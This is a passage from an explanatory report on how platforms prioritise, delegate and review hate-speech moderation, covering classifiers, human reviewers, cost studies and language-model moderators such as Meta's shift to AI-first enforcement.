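Severity is zero if a reviewer finds no violation, so the predicted severity of an unreviewed post also reflects how likely it is to break a rule. The constant keeps serious posts with small audiences from ranking too low. Suppose the constant is 100. A threat with a predicted severity of 10 and 20 expected views has a value of 1,200, while an insult with a severity of 1 and 900 expected views has a value of 1,000. Without the constant, the values would be 200 and 900, and the insult would be reviewed first.

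Meta then ordered the queue by how fast each post's value was changing. A minute's delay does more damage when a post is gaining viewers quickly than when its audience will build over a week.

Meta's system used many models to estimate a post's severity. Some were classifiers trained on reviewers' past decisions, and others were handwritten rules that searched for certain phrases. Their raw scores weren't comparable, since a 0.9 might usually indicate a serious violation from one model but mean very little from another. The system divided each model's scores into ranges, used reviewers' findings to estimate the severity in each range, and rescaled the scores to match. Each post then received its highest rescaled score. If one reliable model rated a post as severe hate speech, the post moved up the queue even if the models for nudity and terrorism detected nothing.

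The system updated its estimates every five minutes and gave less weight to older decisions. It also raised the scores of models whose reliability was still uncertain, because only human review of the posts they flagged could show whether they were right. Statisticians call this a bandit algorithm, after the slot machines that a gambler has to play to find out which pays best.

This helped Meta respond to new kinds of abuse. After the 2021 European football championship final, people posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly added a rule to detect those emojis alongside talk of football. Reviewers' decisions then determined how much weight the rule got.

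Meta used to reserve a fixed amount of reviewers' time for each type of violation, then switched to a single model that ranked all types together. In August 2021 it tested the new system against that model on more than 2.1 million reviewed items. The new system raised the total value of the items reviewed by 13% with the same number of reviewers. The single model would have needed about 780,000 more hours of reviewers' time a year to match that.

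The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. The value is also Meta's own measure and combines all types of violation. It doesn't show how much more hate speech the reviewers found or whether they removed fewer harmless posts.

### Deferring to a busy reviewer

Computer scientists study this division of work as "learning to defer", in which an algorithm learns which cases to decide and which to pass to a person. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) traces the idea to papers from 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The 0.2 for review in the example above is a penalty of this kind. Later work often trains a classifier together with a second model that decides when to defer, and allows for human mistakes.

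When reviewers are busy, every post added to their queue delays others, so a fixed penalty for deferring a post to them is unrealistic. Lykouris and Weng therefore make the penalty depend on the queue.

They identify two weaknesses in the usual pair of fixed thresholds. First, posts with the same average harm can differ in how much a reviewer would learn from them. A short reply such as "go home" may be a threat in one thread and friendly advice in another, so a reviewer learns a lot by reading the thread. A stock insult may be mildly objectionable every time, so a review would add little. Second, posts arrive in bursts and staffing varies over the day, so thresholds that suit a quiet morning will overload the queue on a busy evening.

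In their method, the software first makes a provisional decision to keep or remove a post. It then estimates the harm a mistake would do in each period, and multiplies this by the number of periods for which people will keep viewing the post and by a fixed weight. The post joins the queue for human review only if the result is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting, so the threshold rises and falls with the backlog. For example, with a weight of 0.1, an expected harm of 0.3 an hour and a lifetime of 100 hours, the result is 3, and the post joins if three or fewer similar posts are waiting.

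Lykouris and Weng tested this in a simulation of 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two. Their method stayed close to the best result the available staff could achieve. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to arrivals and staffing but ignored the current queue length.

The second problem is that only reviewed posts produce new labels. If the software never sends one kind of post to a reviewer, its mistakes about that kind go uncorrected. In another simulation, 95% of one kind of post were harmful, but a different kind stayed online for longer and always took priority. A standard learning algorithm never sent the first kind to review, so it never learned that those posts were mostly harmful. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one place in the queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative.

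The method assumes that reviewers are always right and that the platform knows how long people will keep viewing a post. It is supported by mathematical proofs and small simulations, but not by data from a platform. The problem of missing labels exists even without those assumptions, and Meta's bandit algorithm was partly a response to it. Researchers are now extending this work to language models, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026).

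### How much a given number of reviewers can do

About half of the hateful tweets in the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues fell within the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers used this in a simulation in which software ranks tweets and people read from the top of the list. The number of tweets reviewed per day is

M × r × h ÷ k

where M is the number of moderators, r the number of tweets each reads per hour, h the hours each works per day, and k the number of people who read each tweet. The researchers assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three readers per tweet. At that rate, 100 moderators can review about 26,700 tweets a day. The study's figures imply that people posted roughly 1.3 million tweets in German that day and 50 million in English. So 100 moderators could cover about 2% of the German tweets, but only 0.05% of the English ones.

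The researchers wanted to reduce the number of people who see hate, and they used early engagement as a stand-in for that number. They counted the likes, replies, retweets and quotes that each tweet received in its first ten minutes, then ranked tweets by the classifier's score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus that count. A tweet with a score of 0.3 and 99 interactions ranks slightly above one with a score of 0.9 and three interactions.

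With the number of moderators that X reported in 2023, review would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, on average across six languages. The reductions were substantial in English, French and German, and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. (X reported no figures for Indonesian or Turkish.)

Preventing most exposure to hate is easier than finding most hateful tweets, because engagement is concentrated on a small share of them. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all engagement with hate. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion, while finding 80% of hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of that revenue.

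Tonneau and colleagues compared the cost of preventing 80% of exposure with the largest fines that regulators can impose under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, the European Union's Digital Services Act, and Germany's Network Enforcement Act. The EU law has since largely replaced the German one.

| Tweets covered | Annual cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue | 10% of turnover (UK), 6% (EU) |
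| English | 1.3% of revenue | 10% of turnover (UK) |
| French and German | 0.8% of revenue | 6% of turnover (EU) |
| German | $21 million | €50 million, or about $52.5 million (Germany) |

They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. This is convincing for English and German. But English, French and German together make up only about a quarter of the cost for all eight languages. Much of the rest is spent on Arabic and Turkish, where classifiers rank hate so poorly that moderators have to read far more tweets to find it. Technical limits are therefore a large part of why moderation is expensive in those two languages.

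### Testing the cost estimate

Some of the assumptions make moderation look more expensive than it needs to be. With one reader per tweet instead of three, the cost for all eight languages falls from 7.9% of revenue to 2.6%. If that reader also gets through 200 tweets an hour, it falls to 1.3%. The 24.5% is probably too low for September 2022, because X reported the staffing figures after cutting its workforce. The researchers also had to estimate how many of those moderators worked on hate speech, and they used 31%, the share of manual decisions in 2024 that concerned hate.

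Other assumptions lower the cost estimate. It assumes that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, for eight hours without a break. The researchers took this rate from a report that moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day, and chose the upper end because tweets are short. At 600 a day, covering all eight languages would cost about 10.5% of revenue, slightly above the British maximum fine.

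The result is even more sensitive to wages. Adjusting the $20 hourly wage for local purchasing power gives $4.53 for Arabic, based on prices in Egypt, and $5.88 for Turkish. The study's totals imply an average hourly wage of about $6.30. If every moderator earned $20 an hour, the cost would be nearly $1.3 billion, or a quarter of Twitter's revenue. The estimates also leave out management, training and software.

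Timing may be the weakest part of the simulation. The simulation uses engagement in a tweet's first ten minutes to decide which tweets to review, but also counts that engagement as prevented. A real platform would have this information only after the exposure had happened. Removal could still prevent later exposure, which early engagement probably predicts well, but the simulation doesn't measure how well. It also ranks a whole day's tweets at once, whereas real moderators have to choose among the tweets posted so far, without knowing whether worse ones will follow.

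The ranking also gives a tweet with no early engagement a value of zero, however hateful it is, so the tweet goes to the bottom of the list. Meta's constant avoids this problem. The simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, although the study's own annotators agreed with each other only moderately. It also doesn't count harmless tweets removed by mistake.

A maximum fine is not the same as an expected fine. If a company cared only about avoiding fines, spending 1.3% of its revenue to avoid a fine of 10% would make sense only if it lowered the yearly chance of that fine by at least 13 percentage points. With the German figures, the chance would have to fall by at least 40 points. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that penalties affect companies' behaviour only if regulators enforce them. Their figures are evidence that platforms could afford much more moderation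 in some languages, but weaker evidence that the law gives them enough reason to pay for it.

### What automatic deletion does to later comments

The cost rule treats each post separately, but deleting a comment may change what people write next. Platforms can't easily test this with an ordinary experiment, because they would have to leave harmful comments up on purpose. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) instead used regression discontinuity, which here means comparing what happens after comments that score just above and just below Facebook's thresholds. These comments are nearly identical, but the software treats them differently, so the comparison gives an estimate of the treatment's effect.

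The study covered 412 million public comments that adults in the United States wrote in English between June and August 2022. The classifier detected violence and incitement, so the results may not apply to hate speech. Facebook hid a comment if it scored above a first threshold, so people saw it only if they chose to display all comments. Facebook deleted the comment and sent the commenter a warning if it scored above a second, higher threshold.

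Facebook deleted some comments that scored below the thresholds after users reported them, and other systems prevented the deletion of some that scored above. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if the chance of deletion rises by 50 percentage points at the threshold and later violations fall by 0.06 per user, the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.12 fewer violations.

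Among people with no recent violations, those whose comment fell just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deleting the comment reduced that number by 0.12, or about half, and reduced the number of posts and comments they wrote by 4.6, from about 13. After four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in how much people wrote, but those whose comments Facebook had deleted were still breaking the rules less often.

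In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion led to about 0.95 fewer hidden or deleted comments later, and most of that reduction came from people other than the original author. These threads ended up with about 13 fewer comments in total. The study found no clear effect in longer threads.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour by its author or in the thread. Hiding may still be worthwhile because fewer people see the comment. Comments just below the deletion threshold were already hidden, so the study compared deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing. Deletion also came with a warning, so the study can't show which of the two changed people's behaviour.

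The study measured rule-breaking by what Facebook's systems hid or deleted. Some users may have learned to word their attacks in ways the software missed, which would look the same in the data as better behaviour. The estimates also apply only near the thresholds Facebook used, so a platform that moved its deletion threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 might get quite different results.

If the effects are real, deleting a violating comment prevents more harm than the comment alone would have done, which is a reason to lower the threshold somewhat. The lost conversation is a reason to raise it. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) tries to account for such effects by treating moderation as a continuous process, in which a platform combines several kinds of action and adjusts them as users respond. This approach had the lowest overall losses in two simulated scenarios, though real users may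 respond differently.

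## What do human moderators do with a machine's flag?

Moderators mostly treat a flag as a reason to look at a post, and many then look for more information before they decide. It is harder to tell whether the flag also sways their decision, because researchers have rarely studied professional moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 of them at Snapchat and notes that platforms don't publish data on their moderators' performance. Most other evidence comes from volunteer moderators on Reddit or from members of the public paid to act as moderators.

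### What the reviewer sees

In the Snapchat experiment, the moderator saw the text of one post, a notice that someone or something had reported it as potentially harmful, and two buttons, "violation" and "no violation". Some screens also showed the policy rule the post supposedly broke. Others coloured certain words and labelled them, for example as the target of an attack. The moderator didn't see the thread or the author's earlier posts.

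Reddit gives its volunteer moderators more information. Their review queue, the modqueue, collects posts and comments that users have reported or that software has held back. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 volunteers who together moderate 408 forums. The oldest version of the queue lists each item with its author, the number of reports and the post it replies to. The newest version can also open panels showing the surrounding discussion and the author's record in that forum.

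More than 84% of the volunteer moderators said they at least sometimes leave the queue to find context. They read the thread to judge the tone of a comment, or check the author's history to see whether a nasty remark was a lapse or a habit. Some look up how the team handled similar cases, and 58% consult other moderators. Most classifiers never had this information, so it is a large part of what human review can add to a score, but gathering it takes time.

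Professional moderators have little time for each post. Tonneau and colleagues allowed them 36 seconds per tweet in their cost estimate. The Snapchat moderators averaged about 18 seconds per post, and their individual averages ranged from 6.6 to 45 seconds when they saw only the post. One Reddit volunteer described clearing a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds per item for a full queue. That may be enough time to recognize obvious spam, but it is too short to read a thread.

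### Explaining the flag

A moderator who knows why the software flagged a post might decide faster. Calabrese and colleagues tested this by having each of 25 moderators judge 2,400 English posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the relevant policy rule, and 800 with labelled words. For "immigrants are parasites", the rule would be a general paragraph about dehumanising comparisons, while the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the comparison.

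Most of the posts were hateful because the researchers wanted to imitate a queue of risky posts. They also built mistakes into each set, where 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% were hateful but came with a wrong explanation whenever the screen included one.

| | Policy rule added | Words labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | None (0.02 seconds) | 1.34 seconds faster |
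| Moderators who became significantly faster | 5 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 7 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Moderators who said they used the explanations consistently | 2 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

The labels cut decision time by 7.4%, which would save about 35 minutes in an eight-hour day spent entirely on such posts. The policy rule saved no time, presumably because experienced moderators already know the rules. Twenty of the 25 moderators said they looked at the rule only when in doubt, and three ignored it. All three moderators who slowed down with the labels had started the experiment with them, so they may have been slower because they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts.

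A platform's moderators would probably save less than those in the experiment, where the correct labels came from human annotators. The best published model for producing such labels scored only about 53% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Moderators complained about inaccurate explanations even in the experiment, which had far fewer of them than the model would produce.

Labels can also presuppose the answer to a question that the moderator is supposed to decide. Under Meta's policy, the hard question about the loan post is whether "someone who can be deported" stands in for a national origin. A label that marks those words as a protected characteristic presupposes that they do.

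### Why volunteers want to write the rules

Reddit's volunteer moderators have worked with automated flags for years, mostly from a tool called AutoModerator. A moderator of a gaming forum built it, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. It checks posts against patterns that moderators write, such as a list of slurs, and doesn't use a classifier or give a score. Moderators choose whether it removes matching posts or reports them for review.

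For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues moderated Reddit forums for more than a year and interviewed 16 other moderators about AutoModerator. They found that the tool made moderation more efficient but also created new work, and that moderators lacked good ways to check how their rules were performing. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) gives an example of the new work. In 2016, people discussing Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women had to repeat an offensive word, so AutoModerator flagged their posts, and they had to ask a moderator to restore them.

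Such mistakes add up on a site as large as Reddit. According to MIT Technology Review, about 22% of submissions between March and October 2018 were removed, or 17.4 million posts. If only 1% of those removals were wrong, about 174,000 people would have had grounds to complain. Posts that AutoModerator holds back appear only in the modqueue, so a moderator who never opens it won't learn from them that a rule is bad.

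In exchange, moderators get control, because they can read the rule that caught a post and change it the same afternoon. They can't do that with a classifier that a company trained elsewhere. But they usually correct a rule only after it has gone wrong. *ModSandbox* (2022), which also surveyed and interviewed volunteers, proposes predicting, before a new rule goes live, which posts it would wrongly catch or miss.

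Control matters because forums disagree about what is acceptable, and because the same word can mean different things depending on who uses it. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes a comment that the researchers' model wrongly flagged as toxic. In it, a Pakistani user was complaining about being banned from a game for using a slur for Pakistanis. The researchers once ran a version of their model on a Reddit forum to report toxic comments, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it produced too many false flags.

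*Crossmod* (2019) describes an attempt to build a classifier that volunteer moderators might accept. The researchers interviewed 11 moderators from 10 forums, then built a system that combines many classifiers trained on past decisions by moderators of different communities. They tested it on simulated live conversations from two forums with more than 10 million subscribers each. Four moderators who reviewed comments scored by the system said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, yet 98.3% of those comments were still online.

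The system may have found a great deal of abuse that the volunteers had missed. Or people may readily agree to remove a comment when someone shows it to them and asks. A comment that nobody reported may also have bothered nobody in the forum. The test involved four moderators and had no consequences for anyone's forum, so we can't tell from the result which of these explanations is right.

Reddit now offers its volunteer moderators a similar optional tool, the Rules Hub, in which a language model judges whether a post violates the intent of a forum's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities. Moderators still choose whether to review suspected violations themselves or have them removed automatically.

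### Machine flags and user reports in one queue

Volunteer moderators disagree about how urgent a machine's flag is. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey of 110 moderators, 106 used the modqueue, and 56 of those described working through at least part of it in order. Others started with posts that software had held back, so they could quickly release any held by mistake. Some put user reports first because they thought these were more likely to reflect a real problem. One moderator advised newcomers that "Humans are always a priority over machines", but began their own sessions with a queue that mixed user reports and machine flags.

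A moderator could reasonably start with either the posts that software has hidden or the posts that users have reported. When software has hidden a harmless post, each hour of delay hurts its author. A hateful post that users have reported is usually still visible, so delay hurts the people it attacks. When the queue is always full, a moderator can't minimise both delays.

User reports aren't reliable either. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, quotes a Reddit moderator who described users going to a six-month-old post and reporting every comment under it for spurious reasons. Moderators have to review these reports one by one, which leaves less time for genuine reports. Some volunteers in the survey asked for better tools to detect such abuse.

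Teams also waste effort by duplicating work. Nearly three-quarters of the volunteers had at some point acted on an item while another moderator was handling it, although most said this was rare. Some moderators skip hard cases and leave them for a colleague, which may mean that nobody handles them. One said it was better to wait than to act too fast and regret it.

### Choosing where the model may act alone

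Moderators could decide in advance which flags to trust instead of checking every one, an approach Lai and colleagues call conditional delegation. A person picks a keyword, and the model may act only on comments that contain that keyword and that it predicts are toxic. All other comments go to a person or get no action.

The researchers recruited 240 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, and analysed the results of 234. The workers did not have to be moderators, and most said they knew little or nothing about content moderation. Each had to search through real comments and choose at least ten keywords. Some could see the model's predictions, with or without explanations. Others saw no predictions and wrote ordinary AutoModerator-style rules, which report every comment containing a chosen keyword.

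The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half of the participants worked with other Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments, on which the model performed much worse. Even at a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the Reddit comments it flagged were toxic.

On both sites, delegation was more precise than the model alone. On Wikipedia, it also beat ordinary keyword rules. The model could detect, for instance, when "you" was part of a personal attack, so even a rule based on that word could be useful. On Reddit, delegation did no better than keyword rules. People can apparently find where a decent model is reliable, but they can't make up for a poor one by choosing keywords.

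The experiment gave people the same reward for each correct report and the same penalty for each wrong one. A forum that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed insult would need a stricter set of keywords. Experienced moderators might choose better keywords because they know how people in their forum talk, but the study didn't test this.

### Sending people the doubtful posts

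A platform also has to decide which posts to send to human reviewers. The obvious choice is the posts with the highest scores. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared this with sending the posts the model was least sure about, those with scores closest to 0.5. If three comments score 0.97, 0.52 and 0.03 and a reviewer has time for one, the first method sends the comment that scored 0.97 and the second sends the one that scored 0.52.

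The researchers, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, simulated a human reviewer who never made a mistake and could read between 0.1% and 20% of comments, while the model decided the rest. They trained the model on Wikipedia discussions and tested it on both Wikipedia discussions and comments from about 50 news sites.

Sending the uncertain comments gave better overall results on both and raised the share of reviews that corrected a model error by more than 30 percentage points. For Wikipedia comments, changing which ones people reviewed helped more than switching to any of the better models tested. When people could review more comments, sending the highest-scoring ones became the more efficient use of each review, but the system as a whole still performed worse than when it sent the uncertain ones.

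Their formula for the combined accuracy explains the gain:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments the model got wrong

Suppose a model classifies 96% of comments correctly and people review 5% of the comments. The model misclassified 30% of the ones they review. If the reviewers correct all of those errors, the combined accuracy is 96% + 5% × 30%, or 97.5%.

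It is optimistic to assume that reviewers make no mistakes, especially in this queue, because comments that are hard for a model to classify are often ones that people disagree about too. If reviewers get 20% of them wrong, the gain falls from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5, because it depends on the difference between the reviewers' error rate and the model's. If they get more than 30% wrong, the system would be more accurate without them.

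The method also leaves the highest-scoring posts to the software, which is a problem if the platform doesn't trust the software to delete them. Many of the highest-scoring real tweets were offensive but not hateful. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that a platform that requires human approval for every removal could send reviewers a mix of high-scoring and uncertain posts.

### Do moderators trust flags too much?

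A moderator could accept a machine's flags without thinking, in which case human review adds only delay and expense. Or they could see so many false flags that they stop taking flags seriously and dismiss the correct ones too.

The Snapchat moderators provide the best evidence against blind acceptance. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on harmless posts labelled as violations or hateful posts with a wrong explanation. Each moderator judged 80 harmless posts in each setting, which gave about 2,000 judgements per setting, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

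The accuracy figures also suggest that some moderators disagreed with flags fairly often. A moderator who pressed "violation" every time would have judged about 90% of the posts correctly. The least accurate moderator judged about 73% correctly when no explanation was shown, and so must have cleared posts labelled hateful at least 17% of the time. Some of those decisions may have been correct under Snapchat's own policy, since crowdworkers labelled the dataset.

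But the experiment varied the explanation, not the flag, so it can't show how moderators would have judged the same posts without a flag. Its flags were also unusually accurate, with 90% of flagged posts being hateful, compared with only 19% in the million-post example. Moderators may well read a flagged post differently when they expect most flags to be right than when they expect most to be wrong.

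People without professional experience seem easier to sway. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which wrong explanations risked persuading crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. They also cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), who found that non-professionals often change their opinions about a post over time even without new information. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

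The model also influenced which keywords the Mechanical Turk workers chose. On Reddit, where people often swear harmlessly, between 55% and 59% of those who saw the model's predictions chose one particular swear word, which wasn't among the ten most popular choices of those who worked without the model. When the researchers also listed the words the model relied on most, participants' combined keywords had lower precision than ordinary keyword rules. On Wikipedia, where the same word was a good sign of abuse, this influence helped. The participants had no accuracy figures with which to judge whether the model was helping them, and real moderators often have none either.

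The evidence that moderators ignore flags is weaker. The volunteers had Lai and colleagues' model shut down because of its false flags, but that is a single anecdote. The Snapchat moderators who skipped the policy text were ignoring an explanation they didn't need, and they still had to judge the post. None of these studies shows that professionals reviewing hate speech become careless after many false flags, though this is plausible. A platform could test it by randomly hiding the flag on some posts, varying the share of flags that are correct, and comparing its moderators' decisions.

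### Reading hate all day

The strain of the work may also cause moderators to make mistakes. *HateBuffer* reviews earlier research that links regular exposure to abusive material with distress, burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and reports that the strain leads some moderators to quit. When experienced moderators leave, their replacements have to learn the policy from scratch. MIT Technology Review describes moderators who often work long hours on contract, at minimum wage and with few benefits.

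*HateBuffer* describes a system meant to make the material easier to read. It covers the name of the group under attack and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones, which GPT-4o wrote for the experiment. For example, it changed a Korean comment that blamed women for the country's "downfall" to refer to an "embarrassing moment" instead. In the full version of the system, the moderator can click to see the original words.

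Eighty people, 11 of whom had some experience moderating online communities, each judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 20. They measured participants' mood before and after the task on a scale from −24 to 24, where higher is better, and asked them to rate how hateful each comment was from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw | Mood before | Mood after | Average rating of hateful comments | Accuracy | Recall | Minutes taken |
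|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 12.0 | 2.0 | 3.94 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 10.7 | 2.7 | 3.56 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Offensive phrases softened | 10.4 | 0.2 | 3.66 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals available | 10.4 | −0.3 | 3.58 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

The softened text did not reduce distress. Mood fell sharply and fatigue rose in every group, with no significant differences between the groups afterwards. The differences in accuracy and recall weren't significant either. Still, 75% of participants who saw only softened phrases agreed that the softening had protected their mental well-being. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaires didn't detect, or they may have been crediting the researchers for a well-meant idea.

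Softening the text made hateful comments seem significantly less severe, which could be a drawback on a platform where the penalty depends on how bad a post is. It also made the work about 40% slower, so a platform would need more moderators or have to accept fewer decisions from each. Under a fixed daily quota, moderators would have less time to click through to the original words or read the thread.

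Individual participants differed far more than the groups did. Their recall ranged from 1% to 100%, even though everyone was given the same definition of hate speech. Professional training probably narrows that range, but for inexperienced reviewers, the choice of person seems to matter much more than the design of the screen.

Some participants described how the task affected their judgement. One who could see the original phrases said they concentrated on the words the researchers had underlined. Another, who had read unaltered comments attacking some baseball players, began to wonder whether the players had done something wrong. If a few minutes of reading can have that effect, moderators who read such comments every day might come to see them as normal and leave more of them up. The experiment was too short to test this, and it didn't measure whether tired participants made more mistakes.

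Breaks may help with some kinds of material. *HateBuffer* cites a study in which pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents. Another team showed cute and relaxing images to people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text and found no benefit.

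## What changes when a language model makes the decision?

A classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, and a moderator learns it by reading the policy and seeing how colleagues apply it. With a large language model, the platform puts the written policy and a post into one prompt, and the model returns a decision, usually with a reason. One system can then do work that platforms used to split between a classifier and a person.

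### The policy as an input

The prompt can be simple. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) tell the model that it is a policy expert, give it a safety policy and a text, and ask whether the text violates the policy. The model must answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the answer is "unsafe", list the violated categories on the second.

Suppose a platform puts Meta's hateful-conduct policy and the loan post into a language model's prompt. A good answer would be "safe", with a reason based on the policy's two tiers of attacks. The classifier in the earlier example gave the post a score of 0.62, with no reference to either tier.

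Palla and colleagues (2025) call this approach "policy-as-prompt" in a paper of that name. They contrast it with the older practice of turning a policy into guidelines for moderators to apply or for annotators to use when labelling training data. Some open models, which anyone can download and run, are built for the new approach. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy a developer writes. Earlier models were less flexible. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, came with six risk categories of its own.

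The biggest practical advantage of using a language model is that rules become easy to change. When Meta dropped "I hate" and "I can't stand" from its list of banned expressions, a classifier trained on the old list would have needed new labels and retraining. If a language model reviews posts, a policy writer can delete the two phrases, and the new rule applies to the next post.

That works only if the model follows the text it is given. GPT-5.1 falsely flagged many ordinary tweets, which suggests that wording matters a lot. When Machlovi and colleagues combined all their safety rules into one instruction, the model's scores became too uncertain to be useful. They solved this by training Microsoft's Phi-4 on about 237,000 labelled texts from ten datasets, with the combined instruction included.

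On texts held out from the same datasets, the trained model had an F1 score of 0.89, averaged over safe and unsafe texts. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74. The comparison favours the trained model because it had learned how those datasets were labelled, and some of the labels are odd. One tweet labelled unsafe describes police firing more tear gas as a crowd yells "peace and harmony". The trained model also classified it as unsafe. Llama Guard classified it as safe, which counted as a mistake, though few platforms would want to remove the tweet.

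A language model trained on old moderation decisions can, like a classifier, keep applying old rules after the policy changes. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If some of those decisions predate a rule change, editing the policy may not be enough to change what the models do, and Meta would have to test whether the edit worked.

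### Cost, consistency and ranking

A language model costs more per post than a classifier but far less than a person. Suppose the policy and the post together come to 4,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and a million tokens cost 50 cents. Both numbers are invented but plausible for a small model that gives short answers. At that price, each post would cost about 0.2 cents.

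| Who or what decides | Cost per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's classifier | $0.40 |
| Language model, at the assumed price | $2 |
| Person paid $20 an hour, at 36 seconds per post | $200 |

At this price, running the model on the roughly 98 million original tweets in the eight-language study would cost about $196,000 a day, or $72 million a year, about 1.4% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. A company could cut the cost by about 77% by running Microsoft's classifier on every tweet and the language model only on the highest-scoring 3.2%, but the language model would then never see about half of the hateful tweets. A model that writes out long reasoning before each answer could cost many times more, which would make the filter harder to give up. So many systems probably still use the classifier's threshold to decide which posts get a closer look.

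Language models compare more favorably with people on consistency. Participants in the experiment with Korean news comments varied widely in how many of the hateful comments they caught. One model with one prompt should vary much less, at least on identical posts. It can still change its answer when someone reorders or reformats the policy, a problem that Palla and colleagues list among the main technical difficulties.

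A language model is also consistent in its mistakes. A moderator who takes a joke for a threat gets one post wrong, and a colleague may get the next one right. If a model misreads a slur that a group uses about itself, it will probably make the same mistake for everyone in that group on the same day.

Changing the model can undo the consistency. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Fasching and Lelkes's comparison of seven systems suggests that, after such a switch, some posts that were allowed last week could come down this week under the same rules. Users would have no way to tell this from a change of policy.

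The reason a language model gives for its decision can help a moderator notice that the model has cited a rule that doesn't exist or missed a quotation mark. It can also give a user more information than the usual notice that a post broke the rules. But the model generates the reason as text, just as it generates the decision, so even a sensible reason doesn't prove that the model reached the decision that way.

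Older classifiers keep a clear advantage in ranking. A review queue needs an order, but a language model's answer of "safe" or "unsafe" only sorts content into two groups. A platform can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score, though Machlovi and colleagues found that this kind of score deteriorated. It can also run the same prompt ten times and count the "unsafe" answers, which costs ten times as much.

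### Meta's switch

Meta began modestly, using language models in 2025 to take posts out of review queues when it was sure they broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This left its moderators more time for posts likely to break them. That May, the company said it was starting to see language models perform better than people "for select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025).

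Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that one area, the impersonation of celebrities, would need less human review over the next few years. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on the outside vendors who supply many of its moderators. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the new tools are built on large language models and names Accenture as one of the vendors.

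The announcement came with some test results:

| Problem | Result that Meta reported |
|---|---|
| Scams that trick people into giving away login details | The system found 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Impersonation of celebrities and other well-known people | User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80% |
| Adult sexual solicitation | The system caught twice as much as review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower |
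| Ads with scams and other serious violations | Views fell by 7% |

None of these results concerns hate speech, and they may not carry over to it. Someone can check whether an account really belongs to a celebrity, or a web address to a sporting goods shop, but whether "someone who can be deported" stands for a nationality depends on how people read the phrase and how Meta interprets its own rule. Meta does say that the new systems are better at slang, emoji meanings and niche subcultures, all of which matter for hate speech, and that they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. Its previous systems covered about 80 languages.

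Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review in the switch to "AI-first enforcement". Meta's goal is 90% for some kinds of content.

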